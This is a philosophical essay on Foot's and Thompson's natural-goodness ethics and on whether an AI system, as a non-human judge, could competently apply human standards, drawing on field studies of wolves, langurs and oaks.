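# Whether a non-human judge can competently apply standards relative to the human species

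## Standards that depend on the kind of living thing

A botanist digs around an oak, finds that its roots are shallow, and calls them defective. Nobody doubts that she can be an excellent judge of roots without having any. An AI system reads a man's account of how he stopped answering his sick father's calls, and calls his conduct callous. The AI system is not human, and the question is whether it could still judge the man as competently as the botanist judges the tree.

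On many views of ethics, the two verdicts are largely unrelated. Kant, for example, thought that the basic moral principle binds any being that can reason about what to do, so the man's species would hardly matter. According to neo-Aristotelian naturalism, however, the two verdicts are of the same type. As Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, on this view justice and benevolence are good in people because they enable people to flourish as human beings, just as deep roots are good in an oak because they enable it to flourish as an oak. The modern version comes largely from the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010), whose book *Natural Goodness* appeared in 2001, and from her student Michael Thompson, who supplied the underlying account of living things.

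A species-relative standard is a measure of good and defective that applies to an individual because of the kind of living thing it is. Thompson (1995), in *The Representation of Life*, uses eyesight as an example. A human being who cannot see a tomato ripening has something wrong with their eyes, but a house cat that cannot see it does not. Thompson thinks this is because the cat is a cat, not because it is indifferent to tomatoes.

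### Life forms

Thompson's argument begins with description, before any judgment of good or bad. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson points out that cell division is reproduction in bacteria, but part of growth or self-maintenance in a California condor. An observer can't tell which of these is happening by examining the cell more closely, and has to know how creatures of that kind live.

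Eating works the same way. Thompson imagines a shark that feeds by filtering plankton through structures on its sides. It sometimes also chases and swallows small fish, but none of their flesh reaches its bloodstream, and the shark later spews them out to frighten predators. A diver watching the chase would be sure, mistakenly, that the shark was eating the fish.

The observer brings in the *life form*, the kind of living thing an individual is, understood through how that kind lives. Wolf, oak and human are all life forms. A life form is not a stretch of DNA, and it is not quite the same as a species defined biologically as an interbreeding population. *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot's Ethical Naturalism* (a chapter in a volume on Foot) stresses that Foot and Thompson mean the everyday concept, which people used long before the theory of evolution.

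If Thompson is right, describing a living individual already involves thinking of it as a member of a kind. Someone who says that a cat is drinking milk assumes that this is what drinking looks like in cats. The same is true of outsiders, meaning judges that do not share the life form they judge. A person who can report that a wolf is eating has some grasp of wolf life, however thin or mistaken. By the same reasoning, an AI system that describes a man as eating breakfast relies on some conception of how humans live, or at least produces words that presuppose one.

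### Natural-historical judgements

People express their understanding of a life form in sentences like those heard in nature documentaries, such as "In spring the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs; she nurses them for several weeks." The film shows one particular mother with three cubs, but the commentary describes the species. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can therefore shoot a different family later in the summer without being dishonest.

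Thompson calls such statements *natural-historical judgements*. Their standard form is "the S is F" or "S's do F", and they stay true even though many individuals don't fit them. Much of Thompson's paper considers and rejects stricter generalisations that these statements, because of their exceptions, might seem to express loosely.

A statement about what a kind of living thing does can be true even if some or most of its members don't do it. Human beings shed their first set of teeth, although some people keep a few and others lose some in street fights rather than shedding them. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die long before breeding.

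Thompson argues that the phrase "under normal conditions" does not explain statements such as "bobcats breed in spring". Water is a liquid under normal conditions, but those conditions (roughly room temperature) are normal for us, and specifying them adds nothing to our knowledge of water. The conditions bobcats need to breed in spring may include a hormone that appears in late winter, or perhaps a certain altitude, and specifying these is simply more natural history of the bobcat. Adding "provided nothing interferes" does not help either. A cub dies if its mother leaves it alone and grows up if she nurses it. Anyone who counts leaving it alone as the interference is relying on the knowledge that bobcats nurse their young, which is the sort of knowledge the proviso was supposed to explain.

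Natural-historical judgements also differ logically from statistical ones. From "bobcats are F" and "bobcats are G" one may conclude that bobcats are both F and G. Claims about majorities do not combine in this way. If 60 per cent of a population have one trait and 60 per cent have another, the share with both may be as low as 20 per cent (60 + 60 − 100). Someone who keeps combining true natural-historical judgements about bobcats will presumably arrive at a long description that no actual bobcat has ever satisfied. That description would be false as a statistical claim but acceptable as natural history, since no individual is perfect.

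Thompson grants that many of the features in a true natural history will turn up in many individuals, but he denies that any particular judgement has to hold for any particular share of them. This leaves open how to find out which of these judgements are true, and people have made some bad mistakes about real wolves and oaks.

A *natural defect* is an individual's failure to be or do what a true natural-historical judgement describes. Thompson states the inference as a rule:

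- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- So this S is defective in that it is not F.

Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, gives the example of Annie, an Asian elephant with three legs. The Asian elephant has four legs, so Annie is defective in that respect, and she would still be defective if a disease had taken a leg from every living elephant. By contrast, a rule for calling things odd might say that if most A's are F and this A is not, then this A is odd. Thompson says the majority has very little to do with this particular A. The elephant's life form does bear on Annie, because without it nobody could have described her as having legs.

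For Thompson, the first line of the rule, "horses have four legs", is a fact about a kind, and evaluation comes in only when someone measures an individual against it. He thinks that reading the line as "properly constituted horses have four legs", which would make it evaluative from the start, gets things backwards. If "properly constituted" is a vet's phrase, it covers a limited list of conditions that leaves out much of the natural history of horses. If it means being as a horse should be in every respect, there are probably no such horses.

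That explains why the botanist's verdict seems so unproblematic. The rule refers to the oak and to what oaks are like, but not to the judge, so she need not be an oak or care about oaks. If human standards work the same way, it is hard to see why not being human should count against an AI system.

### Foot's condition, and the human will

As stated, though, the rule is too broad. Blue tits have a blue patch on their heads, so the rule implies that a blue tit without one is defective. Foot thinks it is not, as long as the lack doesn't hinder the bird's life. She therefore adds the condition that the trait must play a part in the life of the kind. The peacock's bright tail meets this condition because it attracts a mate.

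Levy (2009) notes that for plants and animals, playing a part means contributing to self-maintenance and reproduction, and that a trait is judged by its general role. A slow deer is defective even if, on one occasion, the swift deer is the one that runs into the hunter's trap. The benefit also need not go to the individual with the trait. A honeybee that finds nectar and fails to dance does itself no harm, but it is defective because the other bees depend on that dance to find the food.

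Foot then extends the scheme to the human will. Unlike an animal, which goes for the good thing it sees, a human being goes for what she sees *as* good, and so acts on reasons that people can assess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes vice, on this view, as a defect in how someone responds to reasons for acting. A callous son knows that his father is ill and alone but, on Foot's account, doesn't give this the weight that a human being whose will was in good order would. People can blame him for this defect, whereas they can't blame an oak for its defects. In *Philippa Foot*, an interview with Lewis, Foot says that the idea of vice as a form of natural defect is "exactly what I believe".

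The condition about playing a part does not apply to human beings in the same way. Foot denies that celibates and people who die for a just cause have defective wills, a conclusion that would follow if human defect were whatever hinders survival and reproduction. She says that inability to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have children is not therefore a defective choice, because the human good differs from the good of a plant or an animal. The standard for the will depends on what human beings need to live well, where living well already includes things like friendship and fair dealing. This makes the theory more plausible as ethics, but it also makes the human standard much harder to determine by observation than the standard for roots.

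Thompson's *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* separates three claims that Foot's book conflates. The most abstract is that practical reason, the power to act on thoughts about what to do, could belong to a life form as wings belong to doves, and that reasoning well might differ between life forms as seeing well does. The second, narrower claim is that it belongs to human beings to act on some considerations, such as having made a promise, that are not just about how to get what they already want. The most specific is that those considerations include justice, benevolence and prudence. A person could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

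Thompson allows that there might be intelligent creatures whose practical reason consisted only of finding means to ends set by appetite, and that they would not be defective for it. If so, a non-human judge needs to know something about human beings to work out the human standard. It cannot derive that standard from the requirements of reason as such or from its own way of reasoning. *Apprehending Human Form* (Thompson 2007) argues against an "exaggerated empiricism" about knowledge of human beings and holds that humans know their own form partly from inside.

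This theory of ethics is contested. Foot herself spent years defending a different view, that morality gives reasons only to people with the relevant desires. Moosavi describes a dilemma that several critics raise. They say the theory relies on a picture of human nature that owes little to evolutionary biology, but if a scientific picture replaced it, the virtues would be whatever traits promote survival and reproduction, which is bad ethics. Moosavi answers that ethical naturalism is a claim about what moral facts are and does not require the sciences to be able to discover them. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* attacks the comparison with plants. Foot thought that expressivists, who take moral judgements to voice attitudes rather than report facts, could not make good sense of calling a plant's roots good or bad. The article argues that they can, and that such talk shows far less about ethics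 than Foot supposed.

Bull elk fight over females, and the elk's characteristic way of life seems to involve spoiling the chances of other elk. Lott believes that human life is not like that, but he concedes that the structure of the judgements cannot show it. So a judge could master the whole pattern of inference from life form to defect and still be wrong about what belongs to human life. For someone who rejects the theory outright, the botanist's success with oaks is poor evidence of how well AI systems can judge people, though it doesn't follow that AI systems must judge them badly.

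### Competence and participation

Knowing a standard, applying it, accepting it and being subject to it are different things that are easily confused. One of Foot's examples from etiquette, the rule against discussing money, shows the differences. Someone knows the rule if she has learned that polite people follow it. She applies it when she notices that a guest's question about salaries breaks it. She accepts it if she uses it to guide her own conduct. She is subject to it if breaking it makes her rude, whatever she thinks of etiquette. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Foot's point was that morality resembles etiquette in this last respect, because a man who rejects morality is no less wicked for doing so.

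Being subject to a standard, knowing it, being able to apply it and accepting it are different things. An oak is subject to the standard for oaks without knowing it, while a botanist knows and applies that standard without being subject to it. A student may know from a field guide that oaks have deep roots but be very bad at judging whether a particular oak's roots are deep enough. A callous son may accept no duties towards his father and still be subject to the standard he falls short of. An AI system is not subject to the human standard in the way the son is, since it has no human life form, but that doesn't settle whether it knows the standard or can apply it.

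A judge is competent with a standard if it reliably applies the standard correctly, and for the right reasons, to new and disputed cases as well as familiar ones. A lucky guess doesn't show competence, and neither does a perfect score on textbook examples, because people need a judge mostly for unfamiliar and disputed cases. An AI system that called the son callous only because his account contained a lot of swearing would reach the right verdict but show no competence in judging callousness. A competent judge can still make mistakes, as competent botanists do. This definition doesn't require the judge to accept the standard or be subject to it. Perhaps a judge of human beings does need to meet one of those conditions, but that should be argued for, not assumed in the definition.

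People who doubt that an outsider could be competent often say that a judge has to *participate*, and by this they may mean any of three things:

- accepting the standard as one's own, as a daughter does who visits her father because she thinks she owes it to him;
- taking part in the practice that the standard governs, as a baseball player does when he steals a base;
- living the kind of life to which the standard belongs, as anyone does who was once a helpless infant and will grow old.

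Thompson takes the baseball example from the political philosopher John Rawls. The movement of a man's legs counts as stealing a base only if the rules of a game make it so, much as the splitting of a cell counts as reproduction only in relation to a life form. But practices such as baseball can die out without changing what it is to be human. Thompson draws the same distinction within language. Having a language is part of human natural history, whereas Finnish is a product of human history in the ordinary sense and could disappear.

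The botanist does not participate in the life of oaks in any of these ways. An AI system's relation to human life is less clear, because it might participate in one way and not in another. An AI system that holds a conversation in Finnish seems to be taking part in a human practice, but it has never had a father or a childhood.

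## How people judge a wolf or an oak, and how they get it wrong

A ranger sees a thin wolf trailing far behind its pack and wonders whether something is wrong with it. The answer depends on a good deal more than what she can see through her binoculars. Written out, a careful observer's procedure looks roughly like this:

1. Identify the kind of living thing.
2. Learn its life cycle and the surroundings it normally lives in.
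3. Find out what the trait does in that life.
4. Compare the individual with the pattern.
5. Check whether an injury or strange surroundings explain the difference.

The second step has to account for age and season. An oak seedling sends down a deep taproot, but most of a mature oak's roots spread sideways through the top metre or so of soil. So the botanist who calls an oak's roots too shallow has to mean too shallow for a tree of that age on that ground. The third step excludes harmless oddities, like the blue tit's missing patch.

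A wolf that lost a leg in a trap is still defective by Thompson's rule, as Annie the elephant was. Finding the injury in the fifth step doesn't change that verdict, but it keeps the ranger from blaming the wolf's constitution or adding "wolves limp" to her picture of the kind.

Nobody can take these steps strictly in order. To know which surroundings are normal for wolves, a person already needs some idea of how wolves live, and she gets that idea by watching wolves in particular surroundings. A bad first sample can therefore mislead people for a long time.

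### The wolves at Basle Zoo

The Swiss zoologist Rudolf Schenkel began watching the wolves at Basle Zoo in 1934. *Expression Studies on Wolves* (Schenkel, 1947) describes up to ten animals in an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. Each winter, violent rivalries broke out between wolves of the same sex, and each sex settled into a rank order. The top male and top female, the "alpha" animals, formed a pair and kept down all competitors. High-ranking wolves sometimes joined forces against the weakest, occasionally killing it.

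Schenkel knew that captivity might be distorting what he saw, so he also watched wolves in Zurich, jackals, foxes and many domestic dogs, hoping to separate settled behaviour from the effects of confinement. He reported that the enclosure kept the breeding pair from leaving the pack at the end of winter, as he believed wild pairs did. He also thought that wolves with no prey to hunt and no rival packs to fight were especially likely to turn on each other. Most of the attackers belonged to a larger race of wolves than their victims.

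He had no wild pack for comparison. He wrote that there were no thorough studies of wolf society outside captivity, so he took an approximate picture from animal novels, including Jack London's. A footnote mentions another possibility, from a 1944 book by Young and Goldman, that a pack is generally a pair of wolves with their yearling or two-year-old offspring.

The footnote was much closer to the truth about wild wolves. *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (Mech, 1999) reports on 13 summers with a pack on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, where wolves have little fear of people. Mech got the pack used to him, learned to recognise each wolf, and could watch from as close as a metre. He and an assistant noted every time one wolf submitted to another. In 1990 and 1991 they counted 80 of these interactions, and 78 fit an order with the breeding male first, the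 breeding female second, and an old female past breeding third. Mech saw no contest for dominance in any of the 13 summers.

Mech explains that a wild pack is usually a family. Most young wolves leave when they are one or two years old, and few stay beyond three, so unrelated adults rarely spend years together with nowhere else to go, as they often do in captivity. Mech grants that "alpha" and other rank labels were probably right for the captive groups, but he says that using those groups to understand natural packs is like studying human family life in refugee camps. Any parent is dominant over its young, so calling the mother of a wild pack an alpha adds no information.

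The picture of wolves drawn from captive packs also affected how people judged individual wolves. Mech quotes work from 1971 in which the researcher Michael Fox looked for the temperament of future leaders in litters of pups, and thought that timid, low-ranking wolves were unlikely to breed in the wild. On that view, a timid pup seems defective. But Mech knew of no mature captive wolf that failed to breed when paired with another away from the group, and captive wolves gain and lose alpha status. The rank Fox tried to foresee in a pup therefore depended largely on which wolves it later lived with.

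Mech's sample has limits too. His counts come mainly from one pack, and he restricts his conclusion about peaceful relations to summer, whereas wolves breed in winter. He argues that a pack with only one breeding pair has little to fight over in winter, but he inferred this and didn't observe it. He would also keep the word "alpha" for the few large packs with several litters. His claim that packs are usually families has much broader support, since he draws on field studies of populations beyond Ellesmere. Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* calls fights for dominance basically unheard of in a typical pack.

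### The wolf that holds back

Foot's example of the free-riding wolf looks different once we see the pack as a family. In *Natural Goodness*, she says there is something wrong with a wolf that feeds with the pack but takes no part in the hunt, because wolves hunt together and the others need each wolf to do its share. She reasons the same way about a bee that fails to dance.

For *Nonlinear effects of group size on the success of wolves hunting elk*, MacNulty, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied 469 encounters between wolves and elk in Yellowstone National Park from 1995 to 2003. Observers watched nearly all of them from the ground. The researchers could recognise 94 wolves individually, mainly from five packs. They divided each hunt into attacking the elk, selecting one and killing it, and recorded which wolves carried out each task. Group size meant the number of wolves taking part at that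 stage, which could be smaller than the pack.

Hunting success rose with group size up to about four wolves, with each additional wolf raising the odds of completing a task by roughly 45 per cent. Beyond four, more wolves made no measurable difference to success, and each wolf did less. By the paper's coefficients, a given wolf's odds of going on to seize the elk fell by about a third with each hunter beyond the fourth.

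The wolves might have been getting in each other's way, or they might have been tired. MacNulty and colleagues found little support for either explanation. Large groups didn't take longer to complete a task, and a wolf that had already done a task that day was more likely to do it again. They concluded that wolves in larger groups were holding back, for several reasons:

- Individual effort fell with group size whatever the wolf's age, and in attacking and selecting it fell faster when the wolf had capable companions, who would probably succeed without it.
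- The drop was steepest for killing, when an elk is most likely to kick, trample or gore a wolf, and gentlest for attacking.
- Wolves without pups to feed held back more than breeding wolves did.

The result is weaker for killing than for the other two tasks. A model without group size fitted the group-level killing data almost as well, and marginal evidence suggested that poor companions hampered individual wolves at that stage. MacNulty and colleagues also expect that wolves might cooperate more against bison, which are bigger and harder to kill.

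The pattern of holding back among Yellowstone wolves is a better reason to doubt Foot's verdict than the number of wolves that do it. Natural-historical judgements allow for exceptions, so a defender of Foot could insist that Yellowstone has many defective wolves. But one wouldn't expect a defect to appear once four hunters were already at work, and to ease when the wolf had pups. These wolves seem to hold back where their effort is dangerous and unlikely to make a difference, which looks more like part of how wolves hunt. If so, "wolves hunt together" is too crude, and the wolf at the back of a group of eight may be a perfectly good wolf. Foot's verdict is safer for a wolf that never joins in, or that leaves a single packmate to face the elk.

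The nonbreeders in the Yellowstone study were under two years old on average, and they included the breeding pair's offspring from earlier litters. A young wolf that lets its parents take the kicks is less obviously a cheat than one that leaves them to unrelated packmates. The term "free rider" fits the behaviour as ecologists define it, but to most readers it also suggests unfairness, a human concern that the observer may have projected onto the wolves.

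People can also easily misread what a large wolf pack is for. MacNulty told the Montana newspaper Explore Big Sky that bigger packs are better at holding territory. A pack of ten would be puzzling if its function were to catch more prey.

### Infant-killing in langurs

Hanuman langurs are South Asian monkeys. At Mount Abu in Rajasthan, they lived mostly in troops of several females and one adult male, whom bachelor males regularly tried to oust. Sugiyama and Yoshiba had already reported from southern India that males sometimes killed infants. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy went to Abu in 1971 expecting to document a breakdown of normal behaviour. In *Revisiting Hrdy 1974*, an interview with Sridhar (2018), she traces that expectation to a lecturer's remark that these monkeys lived at very high densities, and to John Calhoun's well-known article about pathological behaviour in crowded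 rats.

Hrdy changed her mind after one short season. Males who were probably the infants' fathers tolerated them, and attacks came only when a male entered the troop from outside. Crowding couldn't explain that. The attacked infants were also unweaned. Nursing suppresses ovulation, so a new male who kills an infant makes its mother fertile again sooner, which matters if another male may soon replace him. She concluded in 1974 that the killing was a reproductive strategy.

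In 1978 the primatologists Curtin and Dolhinow defended the older reading. They argued that people had altered the langurs' habitat and so crowded the monkeys together, and that the killings were a symptom of social disturbance. This was a dispute about natural defect, although nobody in it used Foot's vocabulary, because Curtin and Dolhinow thought something had gone wrong with the killers and Hrdy did not.

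Daly and Perry (2022), in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, think the view of infanticide as pathology never fit the facts well. In several species, males systematically stalked their victims and calmly killed them, and both the timing and the choice of victims fit Hrdy's explanation. Borries, Launhardt and colleagues (1999), in *DNA analyses support the hypothesis that infanticide is adaptive in langur monkeys*, tested DNA from langurs in Nepal. They had samples for 16 cases in which a male attacked or killed an infant, and the male was not the father in any of them. In the four cases where they could test a later birth, the presumed killer was probably the father of the later infant.

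According to van Schaik and Janson, in *Infanticide by Males and its Implications* (2000), most biologists considered the matter settled by the mid-1980s, but Borries and colleagues still described the causes as hotly debated in 1999. Hrdy's first paper had left room for criticism because it didn't carefully separate confirmed deaths, witnessed attacks, and infants that had merely disappeared. Before mailing reprints, she corrected a column heading by hand to read "Infants killed or missing".

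The explanation doesn't automatically apply to the langurs' relatives. Ren, Li and colleagues (*Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*, 2011) watched two species of snub-nosed langur in captivity and in the field. They suggest that the infant killings by invading males might have been more accidental than goal-directed. An observer who got the first step wrong and treated all langurs as one kind would miss this.

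If Hrdy was right, researchers who saw infanticide as pathological missed its function, and their feelings about it seem to have contributed to the mistake. Critics asked whether "normal monkeys" could do such a thing. Daly and Perry think these critics assumed that only good things can be natural. Hrdy and Hausfater, in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide* (1984), say that human abhorrence was part of the reason researchers took so long to notice how widespread infanticide was. They add that the early field reports were also sketchy, so it would be unfair to attribute all the doubt to squeamishness.

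Applied carefully, the same tests show that some killings are not strategies. Daly and Perry apply them to human stepparents, who have often been found to kill young children at higher rates than birth parents do, and conclude that these killings are not an adaptation. The killings are very rare, expose the killer to revenge, and often follow weeks or months of non-fatal assaults, unlike the langur male's efficient attack.

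### Barren years and hollow trunks

Someone who moves into a house in September and finds no acorns under the oak might decide that the tree is barren. But oaks bear heavily in some years and produce few acorns or none in others, and neighbouring trees often have their good and bad years together. So looking at the other oaks in the wood that autumn wouldn't help. The new owner is judging from the right kind of tree in its usual surroundings, but over too short a time.

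Assuming that whatever is common is normal is a different mistake, and a larger sample doesn't correct it. Mildew on an oak's leaves is a disease even if every oak in the valley has it. An observer has to know what leaves do for oaks to recognize that.

A sawyer who wants planks sees a hollow trunk as a defect. But the wood at the centre of an old oak is dead, and the living tissue that carries water and sugars lies further out. Old oaks often become hollow and may go on growing leaves and acorns for centuries. A hollow can harm the tree, for example if the remaining shell is too thin to survive a storm, but the observer has to establish that separately. Foot would say that the sawyer is judging secondary goodness, which living things have when they suit human purposes. Sound timber is good in a similar sense to that in which a horse is good if it carries its rider comfortably.

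### Would a wolf have known better?

Belonging to the species being judged might not have prevented these mistakes. If wolves could talk, a wild one could have told Schenkel about growing up with its parents and leaving to find a mate, which would have avoided a great deal of confusion. But a wolf born in the Basle enclosure would have confirmed his picture. Each member of a species knows its own life and a few others nearby, and can't tell from these alone whether they are typical. Schenkel needed information about more packs, which human observers later gathered.

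People can judge an oak by its timber or a wolf by what they have read in Jack London, and a judge of the same species would not bring in those outside interests. But members of a species have interests of their own. A langur mother and the male stalking her infant would both be poor judges of langur life, because each has a stake in the outcome. A forester, who is not an oak, can avoid the mistake about hollow trunks just by asking whether the hole is bad for the tree or bad for the sawmill.

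People can mistake what is common for what is normal even in their own species. Where everyone's teeth rot by forty, they may well think that teeth naturally rot by that age. Belonging to a species doesn't prevent this mistake, so being an oak wouldn't help anyone judge whether mildew is normal for oaks.

Belonging to a species seems to help least with knowing what its organs and behavior are for. Hrdy suspected that whether a male langur attacks an infant depends on whether he has mated with its mother. That would explain why males didn't attack infants taken from another troop as long as a familiar female was carrying them. If Hrdy is right, a talking langur could have reported at most that he didn't know this female. People discovered the attack's effect on his later offspring only by following troops over time and comparing DNA. Humans are in the same position with many of their own organs.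 They had always had hearts, but William Harvey didn't publish his case that the heart drives blood around the body in a circuit until 1628.

Closeness to an animal can even make it harder to observe. Schenkel warned that the behaviour of higher mammals seems so easy to understand that the observer struggles to follow it objectively, and he quoted Darwin's remark that strong sympathy can make careful observation almost impossible. Experimenters can test how accurately people read animals' expressions. But a mistake about packs, acorns or infanticide concerns facts that even a member of the species would have to learn by observation.

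### Does biology supply a standard of goodness?

The evidence that decided the langur dispute was about reproduction, and this gives critics of neo-Aristotelian naturalism an argument. In evolutionary biology, the function of a trait is roughly the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Killing infants has such a function in Hanuman langurs, but it doesn't benefit the infants, and it's hard to see how it benefits their mothers. A trait can spread because the animals that have it leave more descendants, even if it harms others in the group. So the critics say that biologists may be able to tell an observer what a trait is for without telling her anything about what makes a good langur.

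The dilemma Moosavi reports about the human virtues therefore applies to animals too. If Foot takes her functions from evolutionary biology, a new male langur who spares the infants looks defective. If she takes them from somewhere else, she has to explain what that source is.

Foot answers, in a note in *Natural Goodness*, that adaptations and functions are different. An adaptation is a feature explained by the history of the species, while a feature's function, in her sense, is the part it plays in the lives of the creatures that have it now. Harvey could say what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, and a doctor can call a heart defective without referring to evolution.

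Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, develops the reply by pointing out that one animal can belong to several kinds. The langur's end as a member of a biological kind is to spread its genes, while its end as a member of a life form, in Thompson's sense, is to survive and reproduce. Foot can then accept everything biologists discover, but she has to explain why the life form should provide the standard of goodness.

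Some neo-Aristotelians answer that biologists already rely on an understanding of life forms whenever they recognise something as alive. Thompson's examples of eating and cell division support this. Land thinks this is the wrong defence, because what people need to understand an organism doesn't determine which standard it should meet. His own defence depends partly on the fact that living things, unlike non-living things, can benefit. Meeting a standard based on benefit does the creature some good, whereas it is unclear that a gene's becoming more common is good for anyone.

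That works well for hearts and roots, but less well for the langurs, because the same attack benefits one animal and kills another. Infanticide helps the killer reproduce, so Foot may have to accept, by her own condition for animals, that a male who spares the infants is in that respect a defective langur. She can accept this without much embarrassment, because calling him defective isn't blaming him and gives nobody a reason to want more dead infants. But she can't reject it because infanticide is horrible, since that was the mistake behind the talk of "normal monkeys".

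Langurs also resist such attacks. Hrdy once saw a male running along a school roof with an infant in his jaws while two old females, whom she called Sol and Pawless, charged at him to get it back. An observer can describe both the attack and the defence as part of how langurs live without judging that any of these animals has failed as a langur.

Land also doubts that people can tell function from accident in a well-informed way. He borrows the philosopher Reid Blackman's example of a deer that escapes predators by camouflage, although deer characteristically escape by running. On Land's reading of Foot, the colouring helps this deer survive only by accident and doesn't make it a good deer. An observer can see that hiding and running both work, and in some forest hiding may work more often, but it's unclear how she would know that the benefit of hiding is accidental.

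The field studies give some reason for less pessimism. MacNulty and colleagues asked whether wolves' effort varied with danger, having pups and the ability of their companions. Hrdy asked which infants died, when, and who had just arrived. Such questions help to distinguish effects that the animals organise their behaviour around from effects that merely happen. But biologists designed many of these tests to identify adaptations. Although Foot can distinguish a trait's role in an animal's life from its being an adaptation, her followers will often need evolutionary biologists' evidence to find out what that role is.

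### Nussbaum's lists

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that animals are entitled to a decent chance of living the kind of life characteristic of their species. She is extending her capabilities approach, on which a just society secures for each person a set of real opportunities, such as those for health, play and companionship. Because a wolf and a whale need different things, she proposes a separate list for each species. She wants people who have studied the animals closely and lived alongside them to draw up these lists. Her proposal excludes oaks because she restricts justice to sentient creatures.

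A list of this kind is more selective than a natural history, because its writers have to decide which parts of a species' life are important for the animals living it. For langurs, they would presumably leave out an opportunity to kill infants, however much it helps males reproduce. Nussbaum therefore avoids the awkward verdict about the merciful male, but she needs a value judgement that her experts can't base on the animals' behaviour alone.

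The proposal depends on outsiders being able to find out what an animal needs, because wolves can't list their own needs. Any mistakes the observers make will therefore affect the list. Experts who relied on captive packs in the 1960s might have included a chance to compete for rank and left out the chance to leave home at two and start a family. Long acquaintance with the animals is a sensible requirement but not a sufficient one, since Schenkel had it with wolves that shared 200 square metres.

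## The argument from the wolf to the human being

Biologists corrected their mistakes about wolves and langurs by learning more about those animals, and nobody had to become a wolf to do it. This suggests an argument about judging people:

1. People competently judge wolves and oaks.
2. Moral judgments of human beings have the same logical form as judgments of wolves and oaks.
3. Competence in judgments of this form depends on knowing the life form, not on having it.
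4. So a non-human judge that knew enough about human beings could competently judge them.

Premise 1 allows for mistakes like Schenkel's. It also gives some support to premise 3, because the botanist judges oaks without being one. Someone might reply that this holds only for plants and animals, which is why the argument needs premise 2. If a verdict on a human being is the same sort of judgment as a verdict on an oak, it would be odd if only the first required a judge of the same species.

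The conclusion is conditional, so a person could accept it and still think that no AI system will ever know enough about human beings. She might think, for instance, that some of this knowledge can be gained only by living a human life. Moosavi reports that neo-Aristotelians tend to believe this.

### Do the judgments have the same form?

Neo-Aristotelians derive premise 2 from how the word "good" works. Foot and the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, whose *On Virtue Ethics* appeared in 1999, both start from Peter Geach's claim that the criteria for "good" depend on the noun it modifies. A good knife and a good pencil need different qualities, and a mildewed cactus may be good as an eccentric art project but bad as a cactus. Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that, on their view, the criteria for a "good human being" likewise come from the concept of a human being.

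Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, quotes Foot's comparison with animals. A gull that can't pick out the cry of its own chick has something wrong with its hearing, and an owl that can't see in the dark has something wrong with its sight. Foot thinks these are plain facts, and she asks why it should seem monstrous to evaluate the human will by facts about human life.

Her readers disagree about how literally to take this. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, notes that she may have meant that moral judgments belong to the same class as judgments of oaks, or only that the two are analogous. If they are only analogous, the analogy has to hold in the respects that matter to a judge. The difference most likely to weaken it is that human beings, unlike oaks, can think about whether to live as they do.

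### McDowell's rational wolf

In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Before, it joined the hunt as wolves do, but now it can consider alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and still taking its share of the meat. If somebody tells it that wolves need to hunt together, it can agree and still ask why *it* should join in.

McDowell compares the general statement about what wolves need with "human beings have 32 teeth". A woman who accepts that statement and knows she is a human being still can't conclude that she has 32 teeth. Likewise, the wolf can't conclude from what wolves need that it needs to join today's hunt.

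An observer using Thompson's rule can still conclude that the idle wolf is defective, assuming the rule has a better first line than "wolves hunt together", which the Yellowstone evidence suggests it needs. The wolf can accept this conclusion and ask why it should care about being defective. It is then questioning the standard's authority, meaning whether the standard gives it a reason to act, rather than what the standard requires. A ranger who can't answer the wolf's question can still apply the standard by observing that the wolf lies idle while the others hunt.

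Woodcock points out that a person who asks "Why be human?" might accept that she is human and ask why the norms of her species bind her, just as the rational wolf asks why the norms of wolves bind him. Or she might ask why she has to count herself as human at all. Either way, she is deciding how to live. A judge instead has to determine what the standard requires and whether the person has met it.

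Authority can still matter to the judge, though. Foot's verdict on the callous son presupposes that his father's illness gave him a reason to phone. If a sceptic could show that human nature gives nobody reasons of this kind, the verdict would be false, not just unpersuasive to the son. A judge could then say at most that he lacks a disposition that human beings generally need. But the same would hold whether the judge was his sister or an AI system, so the sceptic's argument gives no grounds for preferring a human judge.

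Wolves that could reason could also change how they hunt, so the ranger's ten-year-old notes might describe a custom that the pack had since abandoned for good reasons. Settegast attributes a similar thought to McDowell: no empirical finding about how human beings live can validate the virtues, because human beings can always decide to live differently. This is a problem for premise 3, because it is no longer clear what a judge would have to learn in order to know the human life form.

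### Which ways of living are characteristic?

Levy argues that even for animals, statements about a whole species are often too coarse. Worker honeybees sting but drones have no stinger, so a drone that flees from an intruder isn't defective. Among coyotes, the differences depend on where they live. Yellowstone's coyotes were near the top of the food chain before wolves returned, but now they have to live around the edges of wolf society. Other coyotes live on ranch land, where people regularly kill them, or in Los Angeles, where they live off what people leave behind. A habit that helped a Yellowstone coyote before the wolves returned might get one killed today.

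A careful observer can handle this by writing separate descriptions for workers and drones, or for ranch coyotes and city coyotes. Levy thinks the same approach leads to absurd results with human beings, because organised criminals also fill a niche. They take what others have produced and keep rival gangs out, and some of them do well from it. He imagines George, a cowardly gang member who runs away today to knife his enemy in the back another day. If a good coyote is one that lives successfully in the manner of its population, George seems to be a good human being of his type. Levy thinks that restricting the human standard to traits nearly everyone needs to get by would leave hardly any of the traditional virtues, because people get by through both courage and cowardice, and through both honesty and lying.

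Levy offers this as a refutation of Foot. Foot can reply that George survives but doesn't live well. But an observer could follow George for 13 summers, as Mech followed his wolves, and learn exactly how he lives. She still couldn't tell from her notes whether human beings characteristically live like George or like the people he robs.

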